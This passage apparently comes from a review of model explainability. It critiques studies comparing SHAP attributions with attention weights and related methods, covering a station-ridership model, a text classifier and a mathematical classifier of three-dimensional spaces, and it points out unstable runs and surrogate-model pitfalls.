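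The model's instability makes these questions harder to settle. Nakayama and colleagues trained it 30 times on different splits of the stations and explained the run with the best test result. That run had an $R^2$ of 0.835, while the mean over all runs was 0.152, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Repeating both analyses on all 30 models would show whether the disagreement is typical of this design or specific to one run.

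Nakayama and colleagues conclude that their results do not support concentrating development next to stations, though they warn that the patterns are exploratory. Even a perfectly faithful SHAP ranking would be weak evidence for this conclusion, because the model predicts trips anywhere within 800 metres and the outermost ring contains 15 times as much land as the innermost.

A single case like this cannot establish that attention was wrong and SHAP was right, because nobody has independent evidence of which rings the model used. A collection of such cases also cannot show how often the two methods conflict, because researchers are more likely to report a conflict than an agreement.

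### Two more comparisons

Eggen and colleagues compared attention weights in a text classifier with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two tokens. When they replaced the weights with the gradient of the output with respect to those weights, the correlations became stronger and appeared in more layers and heads. This fits Serrano and Smith's finding that ranking attention weights by their gradients works better than ranking them by size. Eggen and colleagues' own scores, which combine attention with gradients, did about as well as SHAP on their metrics and needed much less computation.

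In pure mathematics, *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP and two other attribution methods to study how neural networks classify three-dimensional spaces from long series of integers. One of the classes depends on the determinant of a matrix that describes the space. The explanations pointed instead to the matrix's smallest eigenvalue by magnitude, which is correlated with the determinant because the determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses this eigenvalue as a proxy, which would explain some of its errors.

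However, the classifier never received the eigenvalue as an input. Robinson and colleagues trained a second network to predict the classifier's output from a list of mathematical properties, and applied the attribution methods to that network. The second network may rely on the eigenvalue even if the classifier computes some other correlated quantity. A more direct check would collect spaces for which the eigenvalue and the determinant lead to different predictions, and see which prediction the classifier's output matches.
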